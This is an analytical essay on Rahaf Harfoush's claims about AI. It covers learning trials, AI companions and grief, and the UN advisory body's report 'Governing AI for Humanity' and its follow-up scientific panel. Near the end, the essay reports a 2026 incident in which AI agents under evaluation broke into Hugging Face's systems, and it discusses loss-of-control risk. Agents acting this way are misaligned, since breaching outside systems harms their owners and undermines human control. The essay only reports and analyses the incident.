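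Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9 per cent, probably fewer than ten people, used it only to do the work for them. In the first session, this smaller group's essays were far better than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write without help. Harfoush predicted this pattern when she said that people who use AI to skip the learning would get "a short-term gain" and then lose knowledge. She did not account for the larger number of beginners who used the same chatbot as a tutor and learned more.

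The time limit may explain part of the good result. Most students used the full 35 minutes, and those allowed to use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. At home they could have stopped early. Contractor and Reyes cite research on Chinese secondary students in which the losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students scored the same. They also found six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards using AI to aid their own thinking. This raised later test scores in four of them.

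Two trials are closer to the law firm example. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes one in which four University of Minnesota professors tested AI on about 100 second- and third-year law students. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other used it only for final editing. The students who used AI early did better later, even without it. This surprised the researchers, one of whom, Daniel Schwarcz, discussed the result in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* If second-year students can learn this way, law graduates may not need to work through 50 contracts by hand.

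AI helped the strongest students less. TaxProf Blog reports that it tended to improve weak drafts and make first-rate ones worse. Harfoush expects skilled people to filter out AI's poor suggestions. These students apparently did not, though even good students are far from being experienced lawyers.

The best support for Harfoush's claim that AI stops beginners from learning comes from patent law. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor and colleagues registered a trial of an AI tool for drafting and criticising patent claims, the passages that define what an invention covers. The newsletter The Signal reports that 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part for three months. Junior lawyers' work improved most while they had the tool. When the lawyers worked without it, seniors who had used it outperformed seniors who had not by 0.45 of a standard deviation, a measure of how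 widely scores vary, while juniors who had used it produced more good results but also more poor ones. Contractor and Reyes likewise report a lasting benefit for senior lawyers only. Juniors missing a gain that seniors made is weaker evidence than Harfoush's claim requires, but it suggests that some expertise helps people learn from AI.

Together, the trials support a narrower version of her claim, that people who let AI do their thinking learn less from the task. Even this is not fully proven, because although researchers have assigned people to different AI tools, Fan points out that none of the trials Fan reviewed assigned them to do more or less of the thinking. A firm that wants to protect learning might therefore give recruits a tool that offers hints and comments on their drafts, which would be less drastic than banning AI for 50 contracts.

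### When people mainly check AI's work

In most of these trials, people had a chatbot but still did at least part of the task. With AI agents, a lawyer may only describe the contract and check the result. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further, because people no longer have to work out what to ask, but they did not test this. In their trial, people who learned with AI fell furthest behind the other group on debugging questions, which test the skill people most need when checking AI's work: finding out why code fails.

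This is a good reason to practise without AI, though drafting may not be the best practice. If a firm needs people who can find mistakes, it can plant mistakes in contracts and see how many its recruits catch. To test Harfoush's example, it could have half its recruits draft 50 contracts by hand and the other half draft 25 and correct 25 flawed ones, then have everyone check the same new set. As AI improves, however, the remaining mistakes will increasingly be ones that experienced lawyers also miss, and no beginners' course will prepare people to catch those.

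The rule also does not help people whom firms never hire. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed, and that firms now hire fewer juniors because AI does the routine work that used to train them. Harfoush appeals to individual leaders, but a leader who pays for 200 hours of practice may lose the trained lawyer to a rival that paid for none. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others. A professional body could solve this by requiring supervised drafting for a licence.

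### Love and grief

Harfoush's interest in intimacy with machines predates her talks on generative AI. She told the Corporate Research Forum that people record their ovulation cycles on their phones, sharing information with app developers that they would hardly tell the person sitting next to them. By 2023 she was speaking about lonely people who exchange sexual messages with AI partners. She said these products combine new technology with "ancient human instincts", and wanted designers to consider how the products affect people emotionally.

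Harfoush argues that affection from a machine can move people even when they know it is software. In her keynote, she also asked what happens when an AI companion rejects its user. This had happened to users of the companion app Replika that February, when the company removed erotic role-play and their companions began to turn them down. Many were distressed even though they knew a software update had caused the change.

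A 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, gives limited evidence on loneliness. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice, and the researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, to socialise less and to depend on it more. But people largely decided how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and its findings may not apply to companion apps, which are made to act as a friend or partner, because ChatGPT is a general assistant.

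Harfoush's example about grief was Amazon's 2022 announcement that Alexa might soon imitate the voices of dead relatives. In the keynote, she connected this kind of intimacy with a rise in fraud. The two problems need different remedies, because a ban on imitating the dead would not stop a caller who imitates a living grandson to ask for money, and better checks on payments would not help someone in mourning.

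She returned to the subject at the Festival of Speech, and JLA's report describes AI as "infiltrating" love and grief. That word presupposes harm, but a widow who hears her husband's voice again may take comfort from it or may put off accepting his death, and neither report cites evidence on which is more common. Another objection applies however she feels, because an imitation that answers questions, unlike the recordings people have long kept of the dead, attributes new statements to someone who can no longer object to them.

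### Neither good nor bad

Harfoush told the Festival of Speech that AI will help and harm people at the same time, and that leaders should accept this complexity instead of taking sides. Among the benefits, JLA's report mentions better cancer diagnosis and the prediction of natural disasters. The harms she describes in her talks are social, such as lost skills, bias, fraud and unhealthy attachments.

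This is a reasonable verdict on AI in general, because the word covers products with little in common. A hospital choosing software to read scans does not need an opinion on AI companions. But JLA's description of the benefits and harms as "two sides of the same coin" is misleading, since a society can keep the scan-reading software and forbid the imitated voices. Even within a single product, a benefit does not always come with harm. In the Turkish trial, the same model harmed learning in one version and did little or no harm in the other, because people had set it up differently.

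Leaders who accept complexity still have to decide what to do. Harfoush advises them to ask hard questions and then make decisions "aligned with your values". This helps leaders who have not considered a tool's effects, but it cannot settle a disagreement between people who have. A law firm that values cheap contracts and one that values well-trained lawyers could both follow her advice, but only the second would make its recruits draft 50 contracts by hand.

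## The UN advisory body and "Governing AI for Humanity"

Most of Harfoush's advice is for people who run a company or a team and can set rules only for their own staff. But in October 2023 she joined the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had convened to recommend how countries should govern the technology together. The body published its conclusions in *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024.

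### Members and powers

Guterres announced the members on 26 October 2023. He warned that people with bad intentions could use AI to divide societies, damage democracy and reduce public trust in institutions, according to *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (Henshall, 2023). Britain was about to hold an AI safety summit, and the G7 group of rich democracies was preparing a code of conduct. Most countries had no part in either, and Guterres wanted a conversation that included them.

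Governments nominated some candidates, and others answered a public call. The body's slides, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, give a total of more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Guterres formally chose the members, although a senior UN official told reporters that his technology envoy's office had made the selection with advice from agencies such as UNESCO.

UNU-CPR, a research centre of the UN's university, counted 38 experts on the body, while Henshall counted 39 members. The body's terms of reference provide for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary", which explains the difference. The UN's list has 39 names, including Amandeep Singh Gill, the technology envoy, whose office housed the secretariat. The body therefore had 38 outside experts plus Gill. The UN had planned for up to 32 experts, according to its page *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

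Members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Harfoush as "Digital Anthropologist, France", making her the only member listed with a profession but no institution. Her official biography, in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, adds that she had been a senior consultant on UNESCO's work on AI and gender inequality.

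The body could only advise, so its influence depended on whether governments adopted its recommendations. These could include a design for a new international agency.

Five of the 39 members worked for technology companies. They included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Google's James Manyika, who became co-chair with Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI. When reporters asked about conflicts of interest, the UN official said that impartiality would "come about organically" from the mix of interests. This is a weak answer, because interests balance only when they conflict, and a company and its home government may both prefer light rules. The better defence is that the body needed people who knew how companies build these systems, and that company employees were a small minority of its members.

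### The interim report and the consultations

The members first met online on 27 October 2023 and published an interim report that December. In it they proposed five principles for any new international institutions:

- everyone should have a say in how AI is governed and should benefit from it;
- governance should serve the public interest;
- rules for AI should develop together with rules for data;
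- governance should be universal and should connect governments with companies, researchers and civil society;
- it should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments.

The advisory body also ranked seven possible governance functions from soft to hard. The softest was to monitor new developments and build scientific consensus, and the hardest was to set norms and make countries comply with them.

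The body then asked for comments and received more than 250 written submissions. It also held 18 expert discussions, called "deep dives", with over 500 participants, on subjects such as education, children and the future of work. The principle on human rights had the strongest support. Some respondents asked for a new institution with "muscle and teeth", but the body also heard that countries would need a treaty before anyone could enforce rules on them.

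In May 2024 Gill's office polled 348 experts from 68 countries for the advisory body. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months. The experts worried most about damage to the reliability of information (78 per cent), states' use of AI in war (75 per cent) and inequality (74 per cent). Fewer than half worried as much about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended.

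A second survey, in August, asked over 120 experts only about AI's benefits. Of those who answered, 46 per cent thought AI would probably help a great deal with the UN's development goals in richer countries within three years, compared with 21 per cent for poorer countries.

These surveys measure the opinions of experts close to the UN, not the size of any risk. The office invited people to the risk poll from its own contacts and the body's, and half of the respondents came from Western countries. Answers varied by region and gender, and the body took this as a reason to include more people in deciding which risks matter.

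### Gaps in international governance

The body's diagnosis was that governments and companies had written hundreds of AI principles and guides, but that three gaps remained.

The representation gap concerns who takes part in governing AI. The body examined seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the declaration from the British summit and the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. It found that 118 countries were party to none of the seven, including 48 of the 54 African states but no Western ones.

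The body also reported that seven countries were party to all seven initiatives. This figure is less informative than the count of 118, because one initiative was a G7 statement that only the seven G7 countries could have joined. The count of 118 leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and countries involved only through the European or African Union. It measures participation in these particular initiatives and doesn't show which countries have rules on AI.

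The body thought the exclusion was unfair and made rules less effective. If thirty countries agreed to strict safety tests, a developer could avoid them by moving to a country that never joined the talks. The thirty might then weaken their tests to keep their companies from leaving.

The coordination gap arises because initiatives develop separately. Businesses told the body that inconsistent standards raise their costs. The UN has the same problem internally. The body listed 29 documents on AI from UN agencies and related organisations, but none is binding and there is no overall strategy behind them.

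The implementation gap is the difference between promises and results. Compliance is mostly voluntary, and many countries lack the trained people, data and computing power to use AI well. The body found no global fund large enough to help. One UN development fund's digital programme had paid for only one project, worth $250,000.

### The seven recommendations

The body made seven proposals to close these gaps:

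1. A scientific panel would publish an annual report on AI's abilities, benefits and risks, along with quarterly digests and special reports on new dangers. It would address representation and coordination by giving every government the same evidence, including those that cannot afford their own experts.
2. A policy dialogue would bring governments together twice a year at the UN, with companies and civil society, to compare rules and share information about serious incidents. This would give the 118 countries a seat and help make national rules compatible.
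3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and tests. Three groups of standards organisations had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024 without agreeing on what words such as "fairness" and "safety" mean, which is a failure of coordination.
4. A capacity development network would link training centres around the world. A health researcher without powerful computers could borrow time on another centre's machines. This would mainly address implementation.
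5. A global fund would pay for shared computers, data and testing tools in countries that could not otherwise obtain them. It also addresses implementation, and the body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated equipment and services.
6. A data framework would set common definitions and standards for recording where training data come from. It would also offer model agreements, for example for data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on behalf of the people who supplied them. It would improve coordination between national rules and help countries with little data to build their own AI.
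7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and coordinate the UN's agencies.

None of these would force a company to do anything. The first three would produce knowledge and agreement, and the next three would mostly share resources.

### Why the body did not propose an agency

The body's terms of reference invited it to design an international AI agency, but it decided not to recommend one for the time being. It concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It wanted proposals the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

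The advisory body also doubted the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully, and in return they accept inspections to show they are not making weapons. This arrangement works partly because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and because states control much of the material. Private companies build much of the most capable AI, and the body expected AI weapons to be inexpensive and hard to detect.

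Critics who wanted "muscle and teeth" can find support in the report. The body admitted that AI moves so fast that a response may come too late if governments wait for a threat to appear. It proposed monitoring AI through the scientific panel and named three developments that might justify an agency: the prospect of uncontrollable systems, signs of superintelligence, and systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state. But it left any decision to governments, which may disagree most when the danger is greatest, and gave them no test for deciding when one of these developments had occurred.

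The best defense of the modest proposals is that a panel and a dialogue could start without a treaty. A proposal for an inspectorate might have led to years of negotiation and no institution. This justifies starting with the modest proposals, but the body could have recommended that governments begin drafting a treaty at the same time.

### What governments adopted

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body released its final report. Diplomats had already negotiated the text for months, so any influence the body had on it must have come before the report's release, through the interim report and briefings for governments.

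The Compact included a commitment to create a scientific panel, according to the United Nations, and the General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025. The same resolution set up the policy dialogue, but as a yearly meeting rather than the twice-yearly one the body had wanted.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI closely resembles the one the body proposed. The body had suggested 30 to 50 experts serving in a personal capacity, and the panel has 40, from every region. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. That vote shows a limit of the body's diagnosis, because giving every country a seat does not secure the cooperation of the United States, where many leading AI companies are based. Other governments can still use the panel's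 findings without American consent.

The panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full report for 2027. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was scheduled for the following week in Geneva.

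In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. The objection also applies to the advisory body, which used the OECD's revised definition of AI as a system that pursues "explicit or implicit objectives". In its 2019 definition, the OECD had called the objectives "human-defined". But a definition does not settle who is responsible, and Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment.

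Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. In his view, a panel must meet both needs to keep its authority.

The panel's first special report, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in the summer of 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The advisory body had named the prospect of uncontrollable systems alone as a possible reason for an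 agency, and the panel's finding makes that prospect harder to dismiss.

The experts polled in 2024 ranked unintended actions by AI near the bottom. They were not necessarily wrong, because the poll covered only the period up to November 2025.

Governments have done less with the other five proposals. On standards and training, the Compact mainly called for existing organisations to cooperate. It gave data governance to a UN commission's working group, whose remit is much broader than AI training data. In January 2025 the technology envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which gives the UN a central point for AI but also covers other technologies.

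Funding has been the hardest part. The Compact only asked Guterres for options for voluntary funding, and in February 2026 he was still calling for a global fund, by then with a target of $3 billion. The lack of funding also affects the panel and the dialogue, since a health ministry may learn from them what AI could do for its patients but be unable to pay for it.

### Harfoush's themes in the report

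Harfoush's best-documented remarks from her time on the body come from her November 2023 keynote for Ivey Business School, which she gave by video from France because of her commitments to the body. She said that with every decision about technology, "we have to think about the cultural and social issues". The body later took a similar view, that safety standards should cover a system's effects on people and society as well as its technical performance.

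Harfoush's concerns match the report most closely on people's relationships with machines. The body listed "fake friends" and a loss of cultural variety among the risks of AI. Some members also thought that AI trained on a person's own data, and acting as that person's main companion and go-between, could mark a turning point for human beings. They feared isolation and addiction. The report suggests spending more on libraries, sport and the arts, and making products without addictive personal features. Harfoush had raised similar worries about AI companions in her keynote.

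The body linked bias in AI to data that fail to reflect the world's languages and cultures. This fits Harfoush's example of the AI-generated chief executives, but it supports the idea that the bias comes from training data more than her claim that a tool contains its designer's beliefs. The proposed records of where training data come from would help people investigate such bias.

These matches do not prove that Harfoush wrote or proposed any of the passages. The report does not name the members who feared a turning point, and other members had interests similar to hers. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar, studies what technology means for human nature, and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, audits the data used to train AI. The body's working groups met more than forty times, but the final report's member list does not show who joined which group. The text is a majority consensus, and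 no member had to endorse every point.

The report's main passage on work has less in common with her ideas. The body expected AI to assist more workers than it replaces, and called for training, labour rights and decent conditions for the people who label data. It did not discuss productivity culture, exhaustion or whether beginners should learn a skill before using AI there. Harfoush may have raised these subjects and failed to persuade the others, or she may have thought they were a matter for employers rather than the UN.
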